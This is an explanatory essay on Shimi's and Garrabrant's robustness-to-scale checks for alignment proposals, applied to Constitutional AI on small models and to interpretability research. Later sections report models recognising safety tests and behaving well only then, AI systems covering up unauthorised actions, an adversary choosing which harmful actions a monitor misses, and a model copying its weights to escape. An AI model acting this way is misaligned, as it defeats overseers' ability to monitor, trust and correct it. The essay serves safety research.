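# Adam Shimi's "Robustness to Scaling Down" as a check on alignment proposals

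## Garrabrant's view that a proposal should not depend on a powerful AI

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend, or in line with those people's values. An alignment proposal is a plan for producing an aligned AI, or a research programme that should lead to one. Robustness to scaling down is a check on such proposals. Many proposals concern systems more capable than any their authors could test, so a proposal is often presented as an argument, and it usually looks sound if everything works as its author assumed. To find the weak point, a reader has to decide which assumption to test first.

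Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Robustness to Scale*, suggested starting with a proposal's assumption about how capable the AI is. Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, and published the short post on 21 February 2018 on LessWrong, a discussion website used by many alignment researchers. In his view, a proposal should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, if the AI turns out stronger or weaker than the plan assumes. A system fails gracefully if it stops being useful when an assumption breaks but does not cause a catastrophe. For example, a lift fails gracefully if its brakes lock when the cable snaps, which delays the passengers but keeps them alive.

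### Three ways to depend on scale

A proposal is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI staying below some level of power. Designers may expect an AI to do a task in a certain way, but a more capable version may find a way they never thought of, which may be disastrous. Or they may give the AI an incentive and restrict its options so that the best remaining way to satisfy the incentive has a side effect they want. If a more capable version finds a way around the restrictions, the side effect disappears. Garrabrant checks a proposal by imagining what would happen if the AI fully maximised whatever it is optimising for.

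Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had already published a stark form of this check on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) asks designers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. If they predict that it would then do harm, they should treat that as a bug, however unlikely such power may be. Yudkowsky compares this to rocket software that would blow up the engines whenever four planets lined up, which NASA's engineers would fix even if the next line-up were a century away. The test counts against a design in which programmers watch an AI for sudden gains in power and press a pause button, since that works only if gains come slowly enough for a person to react. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself detect an unapproved gain and pause until somebody approves it.

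A proposal is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant asks only that it fail gracefully, since a system that needs a capability will not really work without it. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, reduced robustness to scaling up and down to two questions, whether the plan breaks when the AI is perfect and whether it works only when the AI is perfect. His *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture, later applied the check to partial solutions instead of weaker AIs. A commenter on that post called the check a complement to the omnipotence test, in which the designer supposes that the AI is absurdly strong. For this check, the designer supposes that some part of the system is ineffectual, even if that could not plausibly happen, and asks whether the other parts would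 then cause trouble.

Garrabrant's remaining kind of robustness is robustness to relative scale, which a proposal has if it does not depend on the parts of a system being about equally powerful. For example, one part of an AI might suggest plans while another checks them for problems. If the first part becomes much stronger than the second, it may produce plans that exploit the second's weaknesses, and the plans that pass would then be the ones the second part is worst at judging.

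Researchers disagree about how much relative scale matters. In the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, one participant doubted that large gaps in capability between a system's parts would develop unnoticed, and thought designers could specify fairly precisely how small the gaps must be. Another replied that a good design would include monitoring for such gaps anyway, with a way to limit the stronger part or shut the system down. Shimi also thought relative scale was less fundamental than scaling up or scaling down, because methods such as adversarial training, which sets two models against each other, train both models in the same way.

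Garrabrant becomes very worried about any plan that does not seem strongly robust to scale, partly because of how he expected AI capability to grow. He thought that it follows a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, and that in 2018 the field was very early on that curve. Large differences in capability could therefore arrive quickly. He also expected partially scaled-up versions of a design to come into existence, so a plan that works only for the most capable systems would still have to get through a period when systems are weaker.

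Garrabrant also conceded that robustness to scale is very difficult, and that developers may have to depend on systems that lack it and be careful not to push them too far. He asked only that they realise they are doing so. On this reading, a proposal can fail the check and still be the best one available, but its developers then need to monitor the condition it depends on.

### An AI that acts on predicted approval

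Garrabrant's example for scaling down is a system that predicts people and uses the predictions to decide what to do. At full strength, its predictions are completely accurate, and it takes only actions that the predicted people would approve of. Its safety depends entirely on that accuracy. A weaker AI would get some people wrong. If the design stacks predictions, for example by predicting what one person would advise after hearing from other predicted people, the errors may multiply, and the system can end up pursuing a goal that looks random.

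If each prediction in a stack of *n* is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then all *n* are right with probability *p*ⁿ. For a stack of 100 predictions, that is about 99% when *p* = 0.9999. When *p* = 0.99, it is only about 37%, so the stack probably contains a mistake.

The formula also gives the length of stack that stays free of error with a chosen probability *s*, which is *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. A predictor with 99% accuracy can make about 69 predictions with even odds of making no error, and one with 99.99% accuracy can make about 6,900. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) applies the same reasoning to the length of task that a language model can finish, and concludes that once accuracy is high, a small further gain makes much longer tasks possible.

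Real systems will depart from this arithmetic. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that language models' accuracy varies over a long task, and that they may correct their own mistakes. If a single model makes all 100 predictions, its errors probably share causes and so are not independent. In the extreme case, the predictions are either all right or all wrong, and the chance of a stack without errors goes back up to 99%. The other 1% of stacks are worse than before, because they contain no accurate prediction to contradict the rest.

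Whether a wrong prediction is dangerous depends on what the AI does with it. An AI that searches many possible actions for the one with the highest predicted approval will find some that people would really approve of and others that its predictor overrates. The weaker the predictor and the wider the search, the more likely the AI is to choose an overrated action. Ordinary prediction errors can therefore guide the AI's choices as consistently as a goal would.

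A version that fails more gracefully would have a person, or a stronger system, verify each action before the AI takes it. One commenter on Garrabrant's post compared a weak AI to a guard dog that bites a police officer because it does not understand the uniform. Owners deal with this by training the dog or keeping it on a leash, and verifying each action is the equivalent for an AI. Having the AI ask only when it is unsure would require fewer checks, but it would then have to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and a weak predictor may be bad at that as well.

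### Whether testing removes the worry

The main objection in the comments is that there is no strong reason for concern if developers can verify by experiment that the relevant component's capability is well above the level at which the whole system would fail. The commenter who raised this was more interested in scaling up.

This objection is good when developers can measure the capability and it is rising. For the system that acts on predicted approval, they could ask real people questions and compare the answers with the AI's predictions. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 randomly chosen questions with no errors, which is laborious but possible. A component that falls short this year may pass next year. Developers cannot get the same reassurance about scaling up, because they cannot test a system stronger than any that exists.

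The objection fails when nobody knows what level the plan needs. A score of 99.9% is excellent if the plan stacks ten predictions but poor if it stacks a thousand, and a proposal does not always specify the number. The test questions may also miss the predictions that matter most. Those could concern actions nobody has ever taken, for which developers may have no reliable human answer to compare with.

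### Self-critique with a small model

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, came close to a literal test of scaling down by taking an alignment method that relies on the model's own judgement and trying it on a small model. In this method, Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in December 2022, a model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against a set of written principles, rewrites them and trains on the rewritten versions. This greatly reduces the need for people to label examples. Anthropic's original model had about 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Zhang used Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion.

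Zhang first trained the model to follow instructions and then gave it harmful questions from an Anthropic dataset. The model criticised and rewrote each answer according to principles Zhang drew at random, and Zhang trained it on 10,000 of the resulting conversations. In a second stage, the model answered each question twice, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, picked the less harmful answer. Zhang used 5,000 of these choices to train the final version.

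On a set of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate fell from 71% for the model with instruction training alone to 42% for the final version. The average helpfulness score on a benchmark of two-turn conversations fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with a drop of a full point in the second turn and 0.2 in the first. The final model also ended some answers by repeating the same polite farewell, with a smiley, many times. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the rewritten answers contained repeated emojis that the model had learned to imitate.

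This was a fairly graceful failure by Garrabrant's standard. The model became less useful, and its fault was obvious to anyone who read the output, but fewer attacks succeeded than before. Four in ten still succeeded, so a developer who relied on the method alone would have had an unsafe product.

Zhang takes the result as a sign that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. The evidence for this is weak, because Zhang tested only one model size and did not run the same procedure on a larger one. GPT-4o also did the judging in the second stage, so Zhang scaled down only half of the method, and some of the gain in safety may be due to GPT-4o.

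Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, found a less graceful failure. They suppressed the tendency to refuse in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts and criticised and rewrote its answers, with no further training. The two Llama-based models became much less harmful. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques even suggested improvements to the harmful answer, so a step meant for safety could make the output more dangerous. The four models were about equally large, so size does not explain the difference. Suppressing refusals may explain part of it, because Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while the Llama-based models lost less than a point.

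Studies of ordinary reasoning tasks do not show a clear threshold either. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models often make correct solutions wrong when they revise them. A model with 4 billion parameters improved through self-training on logic puzzles with two or three characters, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. Yet other researchers had found gains from self-training in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which suggests that the level needed varies with the task or the model family.

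It also varies between the parts of one system. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) had language models draft, criticise and revise answers to tasks such as planning, summarising and speeding up code, and changed the size of one stage at a time. The critic's size made little difference, and even the smallest critic, with 0.6 billion parameters, was better than none. The reviser's size mattered far more. On the code task with Qwen3 models, changing the reviser's size moved the success rate by 50 percentage points, compared with 4 for the critic, and a reviser that was too small could make an answer worse than the first draft. On tasks like these, a developer who took the commenter's advice but tested only the critic would have tested the stage whose size mattered least.

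## Shimi's view that the test is about partial solutions

In his 2022 post, Shimi supposes that researchers have solved some problem only in part, and asks whether the argument for relying on that solution still holds. This differs from the experiments on small models, which weaken the AI but leave the alignment method unchanged.

Shimi had not always read scaling down this way. Researchers often study a proposal in the limit where the AI optimises perfectly, because this is easier to reason about than a real system. Around 2021, in a comment on Garrabrant's post, Shimi treated scaling down as a caution about this approximation, since a proposal might work only in the limit. He saw little value in the caution at the time. He recalls in *Robustness to Scaling Down* that it felt like a criticism for people whose solutions worked in the limit, and nobody had anything close to such a solution.

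By 23 July 2022, when Conjecture published the post, Shimi had concluded that scaling down was "really about reductions". A reduction is an argument that solving one subproblem would solve the whole problem. Nobody had a solution that worked in the limit, but some researchers argued that a particular kind of solution would be enough if found. Anyone who accepts such an argument has a reason to drop everything else, so it affects what people work on long before anyone has the solution.

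### From a weak AI to an incomplete solution

Shimi starts from Garrabrant's example of an AI that predicts what people would approve of. In his reading, that design reduces alignment to pointing an AI at human values. The AI then does most of the alignment work, since it has to find out what people value before it can pursue it. A weaker AI therefore makes the alignment scheme worse, so Garrabrant could describe the whole problem as one of weak AI. Shimi instead scales down the scheme itself, whoever carries it out, so his check also covers schemes in which human researchers do the work and the AI they are studying contributes nothing. He added this explanation after publication because the comments showed him that he had not made his meaning clear.

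A solution can become weaker as the AI becomes stronger. For example, people might keep an AI safe by inspecting it with tools that can explain a fixed amount of what it computes. If developers replace the AI with a more powerful one that computes far more, the tools explain a smaller share of it. The solution has then scaled down in Shimi's sense because the AI has scaled up in Garrabrant's.

In a reply to a commenter, Shimi described his version as a generalisation of one interesting part of Garrabrant's definition. It covers more schemes but has less to do with danger. Garrabrant is concerned with whether a weak AI will do harm, while Shimi is concerned with whether the claim that a scheme is enough is still true. A half-finished set of inspection tools fails Shimi's check but need not hurt anybody unless people trust it too much. Garrabrant's weak predictor is worse than useless, because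 the AI acts on its mistakes. A plan can pass either version and fail the other, so someone assessing a proposal should apply both.

Shimi calls the check a tool of epistemological vigilance, a term he had explained a month earlier in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022). It means the habit of making the assumptions behind a theory or experiment explicit and then questioning them. The term comes from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, by way of a book on sociology by Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron. A researcher may keep an assumption after questioning it, but Shimi worries about the mistake of never considering it.

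One of the six assumptions he lists in the June post is that engineers can try something, watch it fail and try again, as they usually can. In the Apollo programme, for example, parts broke constantly in tests until the engineers fixed them. If alignment researchers could safely work this way, a partial solution would be an early version of a full one. Shimi thinks they cannot count on it, because a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe the first time anyone runs it. How complete a solution is by the time people depend on it therefore matters a great deal.

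### Applying the check to a research proposal

Shimi does not set out a procedure, but his two examples, on interpretability and on aligning one AI with one person, follow much the same pattern. The five steps below reconstruct that pattern. The illustration, which is not his, concerns human feedback, a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly.

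1. State the claim in the form "X is enough". Here, the claim might be that training a model on human ratings is enough to align it.
2. Name the level of X that the argument needs. The raters would have to judge correctly almost everything the model does, including programs too long for them to read.
3. Compare that with the level the research aims at. A project that recruits and trains raters probably aims at people who are reliable on answers they can check in a reasonable time.
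4. Ask what remains at the level people are likely to have when they need it. The model would behave well where raters can check its work. Elsewhere it would learn to give answers that look right, and some of those would be wrong.
5. Restate the claim, or add parallel work. The researchers could claim only that human feedback is enough for tasks people can check. Or they could keep the larger goal and also look for ways to judge answers that people cannot check unaided.

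The second step is usually the hardest, because a proposal may never mention a level. The third can be embarrassing for a proposal's defenders. Shimi says in a footnote that most of the people he has seen defend the reduction to single-single alignment (aligning one AI with one person) work mainly on a weaker form of single-single alignment than their argument requires. He does not blame them, since the weaker form is more tractable. But even if their research succeeded, it would not produce the form their argument assumes.

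One advantage of Shimi's check is that critics can grant that a research programme could fully succeed, and that full success would be enough, and still ask what happens if researchers achieve most of their goal but not all of it. Critics often argue instead that a programme is impossible, will take too long or misses the point, and each of those charges can take years to settle.

The first step needs care, though, because few researchers explicitly write "X is enough", and a critic who attributes that claim to them may refute a position nobody holds. Shimi does not name anyone who defends either of the reductions he criticises. A critic should find a wording that the proposal's author would accept. If the author claims only that X would help, there is no reduction to check.

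### A reduction that does not carry over partial success

We can know what solving a subproblem completely would achieve without knowing much about what solving part of it would achieve. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of solving the whole problem once researchers have solved a share *x* of the subproblem. A reduction is the claim that *f*(1) is 1, or close to it. Even if that claim is true, *f*(0.9) could be 0.9 or 0.

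Computer science, where "reduction" has a precise meaning, offers clean examples, including the following one, which is not from Shimi. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some of them. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Removing a vertex cover from a graph leaves an independent set, because the cover would have included one end of any edge between two remaining vertices. The smallest cover leaves the largest independent set, so anyone who can find the smallest cover can also find the largest independent set.

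Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices in 500 separate pairs, with an edge joining each pair. The smallest cover takes one vertex from each pair, which leaves an independent set of 500. But finding the smallest cover is very hard for graphs in general, so programmers often settle for one that is at most twice as large as necessary. The method in Inkulu's *a greedy approximation algorithm for vertex cover* keeps choosing edges that share no vertex with those already chosen, until no such edges are left, and puts both ends of every chosen edge into the cover. On this graph it chooses all 500 edges and returns all 1,000 vertices. That is a respectable answer for vertex cover, exactly as good as the method guarantees, but it leaves no vertices for the independent set.

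In other graphs, an oversized cover can shrink the independent set by less or by more. If a graph has *n* vertices and its smallest cover has *k*, then a cover *c* times that size leaves an independent set of *n* − *ck*. In a graph with one central vertex joined to 999 others, the smallest cover is the central vertex alone. Inkulu's method returns two vertices, which leaves 998 out of a possible 999. In a graph made of ten groups of 100 vertices, with an edge between every two members of the same group, an independent set can have only one vertex from each group. The largest therefore has ten vertices, and the smallest cover has 990. A cover of 999 is less than 1% too large, but it leaves only one vertex.

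The reduction is valid for all three graphs, but how much of a partial solution it carries over depends on the graph and has to be worked out for each one. In alignment nobody has a formula like *n* − *ck*, so any estimate of the level a proposal needs has to rely on judgement.

### How to divide the effort

Whether researchers should spread their effort when a reduction fails the check depends on some probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that putting all effort into X gives a 10% chance of full success, and that partial success is worth nothing on its own. Splitting effort between X and a complementary approach gives a 7% chance of full success and a 60% chance of partial success. If the result is a partial success, the complementary approach supplies what it lacks with probability *p*.

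The chance of solving the whole problem is then 10% with all effort on X, and 7% + 60% × *p* with split effort. Splitting is better when 60% × *p* is greater than 3%, which means *p* is greater than 5%. So a team that puts everything into X is assuming, perhaps without having considered it, that the other approach would rescue a partial success less than 5% of the time. The check exposes this assumption but doesn't provide a value for *p*.

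Splitting effort is not always better. If full effort gave a 60% chance of full success, and split effort gave 40% with another 40% for partial success, *p* would have to exceed 50% for splitting to be better. People who are confident of solving X completely can reasonably concentrate on it. The threshold can also rise if partial success has some value on its own. With the first set of numbers, if partial success alone is enough one time in ten and full effort makes partial success 70% likely, full effort solves the whole problem 17% of the time. Split effort solves it 13% of the time without any rescue, and leaves a partial success that falls short another 54% of the time. If *p* is now the chance of rescuing one of those, splitting is better only when *p* is above about 7%.

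Shimi takes the failure of the reduction to interpretability to justify parallel work on conceptual alignment research, which studies what the alignment problem is and what a solution would need. But the failed reduction shows only that partial interpretability needs some complement, and many kinds of work could be candidates. Showing that conceptual research is a good one requires an argument about its own *p*, and conceptual research may also succeed only in part.

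### Whether any flawed approach could pass

In the comments on the Conjecture post, William Saunders pointed out that Shimi had defined the check in terms of an imperfect AI but then applied it to imperfect interpretability, which is a flaw in the approach. Saunders could imagine techniques that tolerate an imperfect AI, but he found it harder to see how any approach could be robust to flaws in its own design or execution, and he asked for an example.

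This is a serious worry, because a check that every proposal fails can't help anyone choose between them. Shimi replied by distinguishing a flawed version of a solution from one that is merely not the strongest version. He said it is trivial that a flawed implementation would not work. He was objecting to reliance on an unusually ambitious version of the subproblem. He thought nobody was working on that version or had good reason to think success so likely that the field should avoid the alternatives. Saunders said this cleared up his confusion.

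The check can show that an argument needs the ambitious version, but Shimi's reply also depends on whether anyone is working on that version and how likely it is to succeed. The first is a fact about the field in 2022 and could change, and the second is an estimate that other researchers may dispute.

Shimi described one plausible solution to illustrate the sort of plan he had in mind. It uses interpretability tools good enough to work with conceptual and mathematical descriptions of problematic behaviour, such as deception. Researchers who knew precisely what to look for could then tell whether a model would end up behaving that way, without understanding everything else about it. This plan depends on conceptual work, which a firm believer in the reduction to interpretability would tend to discourage.

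An argument of the form "X is enough" can also hold up on its own when X is only partly achieved. Vaccinating everybody with a perfect vaccine would stop a disease from spreading. But if each infected person would otherwise infect four others, and people mix evenly, making slightly more than three quarters of them immune is enough, because each case then leads to less than one new case on average. A campaign that misses a fifth of the population would therefore still work. An alignment proposal could pass Shimi's check in the same way, by aiming for more than it needs.

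Another commenter located the trouble in the concept of human values rather than in the AI or the scheme. On this view, a plan to have an AI find and pursue human values could fail because "human values" does not refer to anything coherent. Researchers who try to break the term into more basic parts may be left with less than they hoped for. If so, it is premature to ask how completely the AI has learned human values, since there may be no complete version to compare with. The second step of the check would then fail because it lacks a clear X.

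The commenter who compared the check with Yudkowsky's omnipotence test proposed adding a much harsher one. After supposing that a part of the system is ineffectual, designers would suppose that a capable adversary has taken it over and is using it to undermine the rest. For example, a monitor might miss one harmful action in ten, and an AI might need three such actions to do serious damage. If the misses are random and independent, the monitor catches at least one of the three actions 99.9% of the time. But if an adversary chooses which actions the monitor misses, all three get through, even if the monitor still catches nine in ten overall.

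The commenter connected this with inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained system really has the goal its designers trained it for, and corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct it. To survive a hostile part, a design needs parts that keep to their purposes and help repair those purposes when they go wrong. Shimi's check doesn't require this much, so a proposal might pass it while depending on every part being honest.

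### Useful ideas that fail the check

A check for what a proposal is missing could discourage people from working on incomplete but promising ideas. Shimi guards against this in a footnote, saying that his argument does not count against the value of interpretability research and refutes only the claim that interpretability is enough by itself. The same holds for any other partial solution, since a subproblem can be worth solving even if its solution is not enough by itself.

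Shimi had already defended incomplete ideas at length in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, which Conjecture published in April 2022. He would not have bet on any alignment proposal of the time, but he thought the field was making progress. He argues that research usually advances through ideas that turn out to be partly right. For example, the Copernican model of the solar system at first predicted observations less well than the Ptolemaic model it eventually replaced. He takes the phrase "productive mistakes" from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes in the right direction.

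Shimi treats current alignment work the same way. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check. Shimi disagreed with how the center stated the problem and with every proposed solution. He still valued the work because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why they could not. He also wanted variety among researchers because he thought each angle on a problem yields less new evidence the longer people pursue it.

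Commenters on the April post accepted much of this but saw limits. One warned that deliberately pushing for variety could produce odd approaches from people who had abandoned careful thinking too early, and added that a lot of ideas that look like garbage are garbage. The same commenter noticed that the historical examples differ from alignment. A mistaken idea in science counts as productive if it eventually solves some important problem, but alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem. Shimi's check can help here, because its fourth step is to ask what a partial result would contribute to that problem.

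Another commenter objected that Shimi had left out the possibility that alignment has no solution. Mathematicians and computer scientists have sometimes made progress by proving that a problem is unsolvable, and the commenter wanted at least a few people to attempt such a proof for alignment. Shimi said he was open to impossibility arguments and shared a classic paper on impossibility proofs in distributed computing. A narrower proof that X can never reach the level a reduction needs would also be useful, because researchers would no longer have to guess at the odds of full success.

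## Whether interpretability is enough if it is only partly solved

Interpretability research tries to explain what an AI model is computing by examining its internals. This matters for alignment because a model that behaves well may have the goal its designers intended, or some other goal that good behaviour happens to serve for now. Many alignment proposals offer a way to train a model but no way to confirm which goal the training produced.

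If developers completely understood their models, they could check each one for harmful tendencies and retrain or discard it until they had one with none. They would still need a training method that could produce such a model, and if it never did, they would only learn that they had failed. But a check that caught every harmful tendency would make up for a lot of weakness in the training method. This is the strongest argument that interpretability could solve most of the alignment problem.

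Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a prominent argument for hurrying in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), though he claims less than this. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably identify a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Developers would use it alongside training, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but the reduction needs more than that. At the time, Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at about 3% or less.

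Amodei also says that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. Shimi could agree, since he objects only to the claim that interpretability is enough by itself.

### What an incomplete reading can miss

Shimi grants that full understanding of a model would let researchers catch every problem. He then supposes that their understanding is good, or even great, but incomplete. A gap that is irrelevant to safety does no harm, but a relevant one means that a dangerous model can pass inspection, so interpretability was not enough.

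How much a gap matters depends on what researchers must see to recognise a problem. Rob Wiblin's write-up of a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided other techniques fill the gaps. At that level, researchers would notice a given concept in a given place about 81% of the time.

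Suppose a harmful plan involves five concepts, and researchers miss each one independently of the others. If each concept is alarming by itself, they have a more than 99.9% chance of noticing at least one. If only the combination is alarming, they have to notice all five, which happens about 35% of the time. For instance, copying a file and connecting to another server are both ordinary, but a model that connects to another server and copies its own weights there may be trying to escape.

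The second case better supports the parallel conceptual work that Shimi wants, because researchers have to know which combinations to look for. However, they might also learn that by watching many models misbehave.

### Two teams that lowered their sights

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new approach, "pragmatic interpretability", as working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measuring progress on concrete tasks. The team had been disappointed by progress towards full reverse-engineering, including its own. Models had also become more interesting to study because they now showed behaviour such as scheming and recognising tests, which most existing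 techniques handled poorly.

Nanda and colleagues had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. This always introduces some error. Researchers found designs that reduced it, but the team says it did not know how to interpret the improvement or how small the error had to be. The second step of Shimi's check is to name the level the argument needs, and these specialists could not do that for their own main tool. They learned more by trying the tool on tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not.

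Other obstacles were less specific to one tool. When researchers disable part of a network to see what it does, other parts may compensate, so the results are hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work over many steps with outside software, so there is much more computation to explain. The team could not rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time, and called it "one bet among several".

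Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the previous year had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This research particularly included monitoring models for misalignment they do not put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

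One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators needed to know why the systems had done this.

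Both changes support Shimi's 2022 judgement that nobody had good reason to count on the ambitious version. They give much less support to his remedy, because the teams' reasons are mostly practical and neither team concludes that the field needs more conceptual research. Nanda and colleagues are sceptical of "ungrounded long-term bets" and think basic science without clear milestones is like fumbling in the dark, an objection that would apply to much conceptual work. They want research to prove useful within about ten years, and especially value results in the next two to five. Anyone who expects advanced AI much later, or doubts that experiments on today's models will carry over to it, has less reason to follow them.

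### The case for still aiming at full understanding

Days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao (2025), a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing out occasional values, which gives a few clues at a time and can mislead. A proper debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models. Developers are more likely to know when an alignment method will stop working if they know why it works, and may otherwise get no warning.

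Gao thinks progress towards full understanding can be measured. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature becomes active, use it to predict the feature's activity, and replace the model's real values with the predictions. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation was good. On the strictest measures of this kind, every existing technique scores exactly zero. Gao sees this as room to improve, but it also shows how far the field was from the level of understanding the reduction assumes.

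Interpretability has made real gains by weaker measures. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit (a set of connected components) that included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the team trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing model. Gao thinks the approach could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, but concedes that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

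One commenter on Gao's post thought partial interpretability was not enough. They argued that to be certain of the answer to even one question about a model, researchers would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, which requires understanding the whole model. The commenter still wanted the ambitious interpretability work to continue as part of a larger portfolio.

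Research published in November 2026 makes the goal look less remote. Nanda and colleagues had put superposition first among the obstacles. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them, so a single neuron seems to do several unrelated jobs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the evidence for it. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter language model, about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

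Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also finds that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme, reached a compatible result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron activates for both the Gospel of John and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but it adds the name "John" in both cases.

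None of this amounts to full understanding. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and 2 to 4% of a million poles is still 20,000 to 40,000 that nobody can explain. Knowing what each neuron does is also not enough to know what they do together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. Lindsey, writing after all three publications, still prioritized work that would be useful sooner.

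### Correcting a safety test of Claude

Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how useful a very incomplete understanding can be. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% before release. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it chose the most ethical action available. The score was therefore weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

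Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to remove the model's recognition that it was being tested. They used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept. Researchers find one by running the model on two prompts that differ in that concept and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The team subtracted a vector for "this is a test" from the model's activations while it took the tests again, and the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time.

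That figure is uncertain in both directions. The steering only partly solved the problem, so the model may still have recognised some tests, and the true rate could be higher. Altering a model's activations can also disturb it in other ways, so some of the 8% could be a side effect. Nanda and colleagues name this as a core difficulty of such work. Researchers can look for side effects by subtracting random directions of the same size and comparing the results. The team only measured the fault, so Anthropic still needed a way to train the behaviour out.

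The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better. This fits the pragmatic team's advice to try simple methods first. But the simple method worked because the researchers already suspected what was wrong and could write two prompts about it.

A newer tool needs less of a hint. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. A better reconstruction implies that the description carried more information. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so. AI agents investigating a deliberately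 misaligned model also did better with the tool than without it.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions. A description could therefore be fluent but wrong, and the researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods. For now, even a tool that describes a model's internal state in plain words has to be used alongside other tools.

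### Whether partial safeguards add up

If no single method is enough, developers can combine several. In 2025, Nanda described interpretability as one layer in a strategy of defence in depth, according to Leonard Dung and Florian Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). Nuclear plants use this strategy, with emergency systems in case normal operation fails. Dung and Mai accept the strategy but point out that its value depends on whether the layers fail in the same circumstances.

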